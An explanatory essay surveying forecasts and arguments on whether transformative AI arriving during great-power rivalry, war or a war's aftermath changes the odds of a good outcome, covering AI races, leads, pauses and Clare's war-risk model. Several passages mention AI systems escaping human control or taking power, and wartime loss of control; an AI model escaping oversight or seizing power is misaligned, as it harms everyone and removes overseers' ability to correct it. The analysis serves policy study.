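# Would Developing Transformative AI During a Great-Power Conflict Change the Odds of a Good Outcome?

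## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or what world politics will be like at the time. The great powers (states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals, here chiefly the United States and China) might be on good terms, arming against each other, at war, or rebuilding after a war. The question is how much these political conditions change the chance of a good outcome. In this debate, "timing" refers to the political conditions when transformative AI arrives. A forecast date matters because it narrows down what those conditions could be.

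The definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky deliberately kept it loose. A system that could do all the work of human scientists might qualify, but so might AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it caused a change of that size, even if it lacked many human abilities. Two other terms have stricter definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field.

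Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems that help build better systems could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each advance speeds up the next. They grant that this is uncertain, since even a brilliant idea must get through procurement and production before it changes an economy. If superintelligence does arrive quickly, much of the outcome depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers do not yet know how to do this reliably.

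### What counts as a good outcome

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes two standards. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, avoiding an existential catastrophe matters most. Such a catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it killed no one. A person-affecting view considers the interests of people who exist now. On that view, delay also does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and medicine guided by superintelligence might save many of them.

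The same event can be much worse by one standard than by the other. Another war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed some sixty-six million people, would be a disaster on the person-affecting view whatever came after it. On the impersonal view, how bad it was would depend mostly on whether civilisation recovered in the following centuries and who ruled when advanced AI then appeared. Bostrom notes that most earlier work on the best date for superintelligence took the impersonal view, while his own paper takes the person-affecting one. A claim that war "lowers the odds" is therefore incomplete until its author says which odds. Usually the author means the odds of avoiding existential catastrophe.

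### Four settings, two orders of events

This question needs finer categories than "peace" and "war". *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a "tension metre" that would be at its maximum in an all-out global war and fairly low when the great powers cooperate. Tension was low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. During the Cold War, a deep rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them.

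Open war is a third setting, and the aftermath of war is a fourth. Tension may fall once the fighting stops, but the winners are redrawing borders and institutions. If transformative AI had arrived in 1946, it would have come when Europe was in ruins, the United Nations was a year old and only one country had nuclear weapons.

Much of what people write about AI and "conflict" is about rivalry, and the arguments don't necessarily apply to war. Countries at war mostly cannot trade chips or hold talks as rivals can, and they may destroy the factories they built to compete. The present situation is rivalry, though perhaps a lopsided one. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

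The order of events also matters. A war, over Taiwan for instance, may already be under way when transformative AI arrives. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe how war could make people more likely to lose control of AI. Commanders short of time might deploy systems before they are ready, and governments short of staff might give those systems more information and authority. War might also make it harder to notice that something has gone wrong. They call this the most speculative of their hypotheses, and because they study smaller wars, their reasoning applies to a war between the United States and China only by analogy.

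AI could also come first and lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could each believe they would win. A state that sees its rival pulling ahead may fear for its nuclear deterrent, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make it quick to attack in a crisis.

These two explanations call for different remedies. If war comes first and worsens how people build AI, then keeping the peace makes AI safer. If the race for AI brings on the war, keeping the peace may require slowing the race. Someone who knew only that wars and bad AI outcomes tend to go together could not tell which was happening. Both can also happen together: a state might attack because its rival is close to AGI, and both states might then finish building AGI during the war.

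### Risk factors, state risks and step risks

A risk factor makes several catastrophes more likely, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. High blood pressure, for example, rarely kills people directly, but it makes strokes and heart attacks more likely. 80,000 Hours considers international tension, a shared expectation that great powers may soon go to war, to be a risk factor.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) sets out a further distinction, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, each further century without a defence against asteroids adds a little to the chance of a fatal strike. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from a single transition, such as the first launch of superintelligence, and does not keep growing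 afterwards.

Bostrom illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient faces a state risk, a small chance of dying each day that adds up over time. Surgery is a step risk. The chance of dying during the operation is much higher, but a patient who survives it is largely rid of the disease. An aligned superintelligence might likewise end most other dangers, so some writers think a drawback of waiting is that it leaves us exposed to those dangers for longer.

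Great-power war is a state risk in its own right, and the 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. War is also a risk factor that could change the step risk of AI, and the question of timing is about this indirect effect. The effect could matter without being large. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at about 10%, an estimate that McAleese finds reasonable. If war raised a risk of that size by a quarter, it would add 2.5 percentage points, even if no weapon used in the war could threaten humanity's survival.

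### How the setting could matter

The most familiar argument is that war could change the odds by changing how much effort developers put into safety. A developer has limited staff, chips and time, and can use them to make a system more capable or to check that it is safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition over AGI systematically undermines safety. War would seem to make this worse, but it might also encourage safety work, because armies want weapons that behave predictably. Kempkey and colleagues accept that the danger depends on how much making a system safer reduces its speed and capability, which nobody knows for future models.

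Rivals could also agree to limits that bind them both, but hostility in one area spills into others. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American conduct over Taiwan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that by the time governments know how fast AI is moving, they may have neither the time nor the goodwill left to govern it. Scientists have kept some common ground, though agreeing on research topics is much easier than agreeing to hold back a weapon. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of all competitors. Their contributors include people from Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic.

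The setting can also change how fast AI advances and how long a lead one developer or country has over the next. A frightened government may pour money into AI, while a blockade or a missile may cut off the supply of chips. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a short lead could grow into a decisive advantage, enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any such advantage.

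The last issue is who ends up in charge. War moves power between states, and within them from companies and civilian ministries to generals and security services. Whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives may keep it for a very long time. Rendall and colleagues add that the AI itself could escape human control and take power, a possibility that earlier writers on the balance of power did not need to consider.

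These routes can have opposite effects on the outcome. A war that wrecked chip factories might give safety researchers extra years but also end the talks in which governments could have used them. Showing that war is bad for safety effort, or for diplomacy, is therefore not enough to conclude that it is bad for the outcome as a whole.

### Why the date matters now

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than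 top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, even the one who expected the automated researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The estimate that most changed their forecast came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This figure is rough and covers only one company; METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast does not depend entirely on it. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from other data, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, they get dates between late 2027 and the middle of 2028. An automated AI researcher would not yet have transformed society, but it could make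 AI that does so arrive much sooner.

Others expect a longer wait. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. He cares more about the spread than the median, because a later arrival gives the world more time to change. If transformative AI came in 2028, the American president and the leading companies would probably be the same as now. He suggests that by 2035 China might have a strong chip industry of its own, or might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

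*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an even slower forecast. Its expert panel's median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, is 2050. That date deserves some suspicion. The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Both of these slower forecasts also predate METR's estimate.

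The date when transformative AI is developed affects whether it is likely to arrive during a rivalry, a war or a war's aftermath. According to 80,000 Hours, about two great-power wars have broken out per century over the past five hundred years, which implies a 2% chance each year if the rate is constant. At that rate, the chance that one starts is about 2% by the end of 2027, more than 20% by the end of 2038 and nearly 40% by the end of 2050. This calculation is crude because nuclear weapons may have made such wars rarer, and a race for AI may make them more likely. The 80,000 Hours profile considers more than the historical average and puts the chance at about one in three before 2050. If AI comes very soon, it will most likely come during the present rivalry, and the politics of the next year or two will matter most. If it takes decades, a war or its aftermath becomes a serious possibility.

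There are four competing views on what this implies. The first is that hostility between great powers lowers the odds of a good outcome, because frightened governments cut corners on safety and cannot agree on limits. The second is that the size of the lead matters more than world politics, because only a developer well ahead of its rivals can risk stopping to check its work. The third is that a dangerous world is a reason to wait less before building superintelligence, because every year without an aligned one adds to the state risk. The fourth is that a great war might slow AI down by cutting off chips and money, giving alignment research more time.

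## The view that hostility between great powers lowers the odds

On this view, the expectation of war is enough to lower the odds. A government that fears attack wants powerful AI sooner and is more likely to want it as a weapon. War itself would add to the pressure. In a 2018 talk, Brian Tse argued that war between great powers sharply increases the risk of a global catastrophe, partly because it makes the development of unsafe technology more likely.

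### Frightened governments and powerful AI

The researcher Brian Tomasik applied this idea to AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected governments to end up controlling AGI, because he doubted that the armed forces of powerful countries would leave it in private hands. The Manhattan Project and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had convinced him that the American state can make technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. But he allowed that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to step in, or that its developers might hide from the authorities or move abroad.

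Tomasik thought that if governments build AGI, hostility between them would encourage them to skimp on safety to improve their chance of finishing first. It would also give them worse aims, because frightened states are more inclined to use AI against others. Governments might also handle AGI badly because they fail to see its dangers, and he thought international conflict would make this more likely.

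He also asked whose interests the finished AI would serve. Some alignment researchers have hoped to build AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. If this worked perfectly, it might not matter much which country did it, because Americans who reflected for long enough would presumably come to care about Chinese people too. Tomasik was more worried about cruder methods, in which an AI adds up the present wishes of whichever people its makers decide to count. He thought that during something like the Cold War, an American team would struggle to persuade anyone that it should count the Chinese. The AI might then do exactly what its makers intended and still be a disaster for a large part of humanity, which more spending on alignment would not prevent.

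Tomasik doubted parts of the argument. Bostrom had pointed out that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so secrecy might slow both kinds of work, and he could not tell which effect was larger. He also thought a race between governments could easily be better than a free-for-all among a dozen private developers, because governments can at least bargain with each other and may be able to halt private projects.

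Private companies, not governments, have built the leading systems so far, and better relations between Washington and Beijing would not have stopped them from racing each other. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord describes a race between OpenAI and DeepMind in the early 2020s that became a contest between Microsoft and Google in 2023. He worried that these big companies understood the risks less well than the laboratories did and would push the laboratories into riskier releases.

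The usual way to stop companies from undercutting one another on safety is for a government to impose the same rules on all of them. But a government is less likely to do so if it fears that the rules will help a hostile rival abroad. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. This version of the argument holds even if Tomasik was wrong to expect governments to take over.

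### Safety plans that need peace

One of the plans McAleese favours is "differential technological development", Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Slowing AI alone would leave the world exposed for longer to other new dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Slowing all the dangerous technologies together would avoid this problem, but it would require agreement among most of the countries able to develop them. McAleese argues that such a plan might need a peaceful political climate, and that coordination could become much harder if relations merely worsened. He adds that people in desperate circumstances may be willing to try any technology that might help. He has climate change in mind, but the same could be true of a country losing a war.

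McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, though he calls this very uncertain. By that guess, if hostility prevented a five-year slowdown that the great powers would otherwise have agreed to, the risk would be about five points higher. That increase is larger than most estimates of the existential risk from war itself. However, the history of arms control gives only limited reason to expect that friendlier powers would have agreed to slow down.

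McAleese concludes that governments and laboratories should use the strategies that depend on cooperation while peace lasts. If they wait for an obvious danger from AI to bring enemies together, the cooperation may be brief. Ord now thinks a common threat unites people for only a few months. He had written that humanity would unite if, say, an asteroid were visibly heading for Earth, but Covid changed his mind. Countries pulled together at first, he says, but the response later split along existing national and political lines, and mistrust between two great powers hindered efforts to find out how the pandemic began. If an AI accident gave the world a similar warning, governments that already had working relations would be better placed to use the few months of unity.

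### How much risk does war add?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that existential risk over the century would fall by about a tenth if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He put the total risk at one in six, an estimate that also appears in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), so great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. He assigned only 0.1% to nuclear war, so most of the harm he attributed to great-power war must come from its effect on other risks, including AI. He did not say how much of it comes through AI, but if war worsened every risk in the same proportion, AI's share would be about one percentage point.

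Ord calls the opposite of a risk factor a "security factor". The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* defines this as something that lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe. Lasting peace between the great powers would be one.

When he wrote the book, Ord found it almost unthinkable that the great powers would fight each other in the 2020s. By 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he thought that the risk from nuclear weapons had gone up and that the world's stockpiles would probably grow again. Yet he did not raise his estimate of the risk from AI. He thought the increase in racing was bad but saw a great improvement in governance, including a declaration on AI safety that 28 countries and the European Union signed in 2023. So he did not think that several years of worsening relations between the great powers had clearly made the outlook for AI worse.

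### Clare's model of war and new weapons

Stephen Clare, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict, tried in 2022 to estimate the risk by examining each route from war to catastrophe separately. He had no academic background in international relations, but he read several long reviews of the research and spoke to about twenty experts. He counted the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers. He put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He estimated the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war in the same period at 1–2%, which fits well with Ord's estimate.

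Some routes, such as nuclear war, contributed very little to the risk in Clare's model. For nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, several unlikely things must all happen: the fighting must go nuclear, the fires must produce enough smoke to cause a severe nuclear winter, and the survivors must die out or never recover. Clare thought a large nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia had perhaps a 5% chance of causing such a winter. More than 99% of the risk in his model came from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

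Clare estimated the danger from these weapons twice, once for a century without a great-power war and once for a century with one.

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative new weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys it, if it exists | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe, if someone deploys it | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

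Few leaders would knowingly use a weapon that could kill their own people along with everyone else. Clare was more concerned with accidents, and with commanders who fear defeat and risk using a weapon they have not properly tested. He considered the last step more dangerous in wartime because armies at war would probably use such weapons on a larger scale.

Multiplying 50% for the first step by the midpoints of the ranges for the other two gives a chance of catastrophe of about 0.7% without a war (0.5 × 0.175 × 0.0755) and about 3.2% with one (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1275). On these midpoints, war makes the catastrophe nearly five times as likely, mainly because it makes deployment almost three times as likely. This calculation is only an illustration; Clare used software that calculates with whole ranges.

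Weighted by Clare's 35% chance of war, the average risk across the two cases is about 1.5%, within his overall estimate of 1–2%. Guaranteeing peace would remove only about 0.9 percentage points, because a 0.7% risk would remain even if everyone knew that no war was coming. The ranges also overlap considerably. At their extremes, with the first step still at 50%, they allow a risk as high as 2.3% in peace and as low as 0.08% in war. Clare expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research.

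The fivefold increase should not be applied to AGI, because Clare's estimates are for new weapons in general, which could include biological or directed-energy weapons as well as military AI. A weapon can be stored until a war begins, but companies sell AI to the public in peacetime, so a war could not make its deployment three times as likely. War might make AGI's release earlier or more dangerous, but Clare did not estimate either effect. He also left open how much of the risk comes from AI, which he called a key question in the field.

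### Who wins the war, and what happens afterwards

A war could also do lasting harm by putting the wrong people in charge. The winners of great wars have often written the rules for the peace; the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council were all on the winning side in 1945. Clare considered whether a future victor could make its rule permanent. Better surveillance would help it find and suppress opponents, and AI rulers would not age and die, so there would be no succession struggles. He gave a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world after a great-power war, and a 1% chance that its rule would then be secure enough to last forever, for a combined chance of one in 10,000.

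The second of those numbers looks too low for a war around the time of transformative AI, because advanced AI might provide surveillance and ageless rulers. Raising the chance of permanence from 1% to 10%, with everything else unchanged, would make the combined risk one in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate for nuclear war. In its later profile, 80,000 Hours gives more weight to this danger for much the same reason, but also says that war does not always change the world's long-term direction for the worse. Before the Second World War most of the world was autocratic, and a wave of new democracies followed the Allied victory.

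The possibility of a permanent victor makes it harder to say what a responsible government should do. If a country that cares about the distant future cuts its army to calm its rivals, war becomes less likely, but the less scrupulous side becomes more likely to win if war comes anyway. Clare gave the example of British and American rearmament before the Second World War, which may have been right even if it made the war more likely, provided that the rise of fascism was inevitable. This consideration hardly mattered in his model because permanent rule was so improbable, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who thought that AI had made permanent rule easier.

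Clare also estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a weakened civilisation would succumb to a second disaster after the war. He expected recovery to be fairly quick, as it was in Europe after 1945. When a reader objected that a lot could happen during even a century of recovery, Clare conceded that he had been assuming history's most important events would not happen until civilisation had recovered, and that this assumption was questionable. Unless the war destroyed the industry that makes advanced chips, transformative AI could arrive during the recovery, while borders were still in dispute and emergency governments were still in office.

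### Tension without war

Clare's model does not estimate the effects of tension without war, which is the great powers' current situation. He thought tension would probably make it harder for countries to cooperate against other risks and speed up the development of dangerous weapons. But he was too unsure of the size of these effects, and even of their net direction, to include them.

He could see two ways tension might help. One is that rival countries tend to adopt different policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Covid, he suggested, might have been worse if every country had responded as the United States did. This advantage depends on the damage from a bad policy staying mostly inside one country, and with superintelligence it might not. If a single uncontrolled system could threaten everyone, a variety of approaches would give the world more chances to fail.

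Tension also encourages states to develop defences, some of which would protect against accidents as well as attacks. Better computer security, for example, could make it harder for a rival to steal an AI system and perhaps also harder for the system to escape. Clare thought a tense world could be safer than a calm one if its defences prevented more harm from accidents than it suffered from attacks, though he did not argue that this was likely.

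Several of the academics Clare consulted, he said, "kind of hated" the model. Some complained that it lacked feedback loops. For example, a new weapon can frighten a rival, which may then build more weapons of its own. Others pointed out that it omitted rogue states and regional quarrels like those in the Balkans that led to the First World War. Clare accepted that readers could learn little from the model about how a tense world differs from a calm one. He had left out smaller states mostly for practical reasons, though he also believed that the great powers were responsible for most of the risk.

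Later work has reduced this uncertainty only a little. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, published with a Canadian think tank, examines seven ways competition might affect catastrophic risks, through wars, accidents or the spread of dangerous technologies. For most of them, more intense competition seemed likely to raise the risk, though the size of the effects was very uncertain and, in some cases, so was the direction. This somewhat supports the view that hostility is bad on balance, but it does not show how bad it is for AI in particular.

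The more recent numbers from 80,000 Hours do not settle that either. Its estimate for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war leaves out the risk of most interest in this debate, that a breakdown in cooperation leads someone to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI system. Its forecast of a great-power war before 2050 also counts any conflict between great powers with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A short border war between China and India would qualify but might have little effect on AI. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would have a larger effect because of Taiwan's chip factories.

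### The triple risk of an AI race

Rendall and colleagues give the most recent full statement of this view in a paper published in October 2026. They argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, or letting the AI escape human control. They consider the third risk potentially far worse than the other two, because everyone could lose at once.

People who hold this view start from the claim that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They argue that racing leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and researchers away from it. Racing also makes the two countries less willing to work together on safety, and it increases secrecy, so outsiders cannot properly debate the risks. This part of the argument is based partly on formal models of when competitors in a race will cut back on safety.

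Fear of a rival can also make officials accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who regard defeat as intolerable might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe. If several can launch a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go first. Researchers call this the "unilateralist's curse". One cautious government cannot prevent it alone, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to cooperate as well as take their own precautions.

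The paper gives good reasons to expect a race to be dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how much danger a race would add. It also compares racing with restraint, rather than war with peace. These comparisons differ because two friendly states might race for profit, and two hostile states might not race if one of them thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that an all-out race is under way, because they do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and because Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations in the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies the story supports. The danger is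 that China hears the story and decides to start racing. In 2013, a friend warned Tomasik that writing about an AI arms race might help to start one. He decided that the risk was small because films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar. Rendall and colleagues have more reason to worry than he did, because an American president now says that whoever wins AI wins.

They also describe a kind of cooperation that might survive bad relations. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share whatever it learns about alignment. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. If alignment methods were as easy to share, hostility would do less damage than Tomasik and McAleese feared.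 But the receiving government must also be willing to use them, and one that believed it was three months behind might not use a method that took six months to apply.

Some people accept that misaligned AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, Washington could use part of it for extra alignment work when it mattered most, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm it and overthrow its government, without unacceptable consequences. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) also discusses. Aschenbrenner's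 plan also depends on the American government choosing to give up some of its lead for safety. The Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI, but Rendall and colleagues find little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

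## The view that the size of the lead matters more

People who hold this view do not expect Washington and Beijing to trust each other by the time transformative AI arrives, so they ask who will be ahead and by how much.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq, but its weapons were twenty to thirty years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved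 itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He even expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

If the stakes are that high, neither side can accept coming second, so he considers a tight race the most dangerous case. During an intelligence explosion, a developer might need to wait six months for better evidence that its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. He expects the United States to do neither if its lead is only two months, but with a two-year lead it could do both and still finish first.

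Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty signed before an American victory is certain. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was sure to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

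His precedent is the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build the bomb. But that bargain mostly bound weaker states. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and later built its own.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*. In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and hold its adversaries back. It would use military superiority to pressure its opponents and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until they preferred joining to competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would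 keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

In 2026 Amodei still wanted the coalition, but he said more about caution. In January, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he called on democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, but to let any country that met the coalition's standards join. At home, he asked for a law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones.

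By December Amodei had also published two essays under the title "We must pace the frontier". In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) link to both essays when they call for "pacing", which means slowing AI down to make more time for safety and security work. In 2024 Amodei had used the phrase "scaling quickly".

His company, Anthropic, wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China. Its *2028* (2026) argues that they could have that lead by 2028 if they close the gaps in their chip export rules and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. In its pessimistic scenario, China is only a few months behind, and Anthropic fears that such a close race would weaken safety checks and discourage regulation. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but thinks they will go best if the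 United States has a large advantage. It gives no example of a large lead making such talks succeed. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this advice, because it would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

### What this implies for timing

On this view, the best time for transformative AI to arrive is when the lead is widest, even if relations are bad. A tense world in which the leader is two years ahead may be safer than a calm one in which two countries are level. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were level, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. Better relations might weaken that incentive, but the two would still compete for money and prestige.

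Tension and the lead also affect each other. Withholding chips from a rival widens the lead but is also a hostile act. Better relations might reopen the chip trade and narrow the lead. Two people who care about safety could therefore want opposite policies, because one gives priority to good relations and the other to a larger lead.

For those who prefer a wide lead, the best time for AI to arrive depends on how the American lead will change. They have reason to want AI soon if the lead is about to shrink, and to wait if export rules will widen it for years. Anthropic thinks we may look back on 2026 as America's chance to break away, which suggests that it expects the lead to grow if Washington acts. But Ord suggests that China might have a strong chip industry by 2035, so the lead could be smaller if AI arrives later.

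Aschenbrenner still thinks world politics matters. He noted that many forecasts put AGI around 2027, the year by which China was expected to be ready to invade Taiwan. He saw a real chance that the last stage of the race would happen during a world war, and wrote that in that case "all bets are off". His argument for a wide lead concerns rivalry short of open war. A war could destroy the lead along with the data centres that produced it.

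### How a developer burns a lead

Bostrom describes how a frontrunner could "burn" its lead by pausing while it is still ahead. Suppose a company can build AGI in January and its closest competitor will be able to in July. The company holds off on full deployment and spends the next few months testing the system and adding precautions. The competitor keeps working, so the lead shrinks by a month for each month of the pause. If the company resumes in May, it is still two months ahead. By July it has no lead left, and the pause ends whether or not the work is finished, unless the evidence of danger persuades the competitor to stop too. Even then, others will catch up eventually.

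Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it does not require a new regulator and, since it ends by itself, is unlikely to become a permanent ban. He also thinks a short pause could help a lot. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system and use its help, so he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. If he is right, the first months of a lead are the most valuable. But this pattern is an assumption of his model, and nobody has yet been able to test it.

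Early in 2026 Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. He meant one developer's lead over all its competitors, and the gap between two countries can be much larger. If an American company were two months ahead of another American company and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, it could pause alone for only two months before a competitor caught up. To use all eight months, the American companies would have to pause together, either by agreement or because their government made them. tilmanr and Schaeffer favour this kind of pacing if no deal with China is possible.

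### How far ahead is the United States?

Recent estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

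Other estimates compare test scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6% lower than American ones in June, compared with an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the followers are just as many months behind, so a gap of 3% and a gap of eight months could both be correct.

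Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so they probably flattered its model.

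CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. In April Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the true American lead may have been longer than eight months. Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private, which makes the gap harder to measure from outside. But none of these estimates comes close to Aschenbrenner's two years, or even to the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's range. People who think the size of the lead matters more would see the present situation as close to the tight race they fear.

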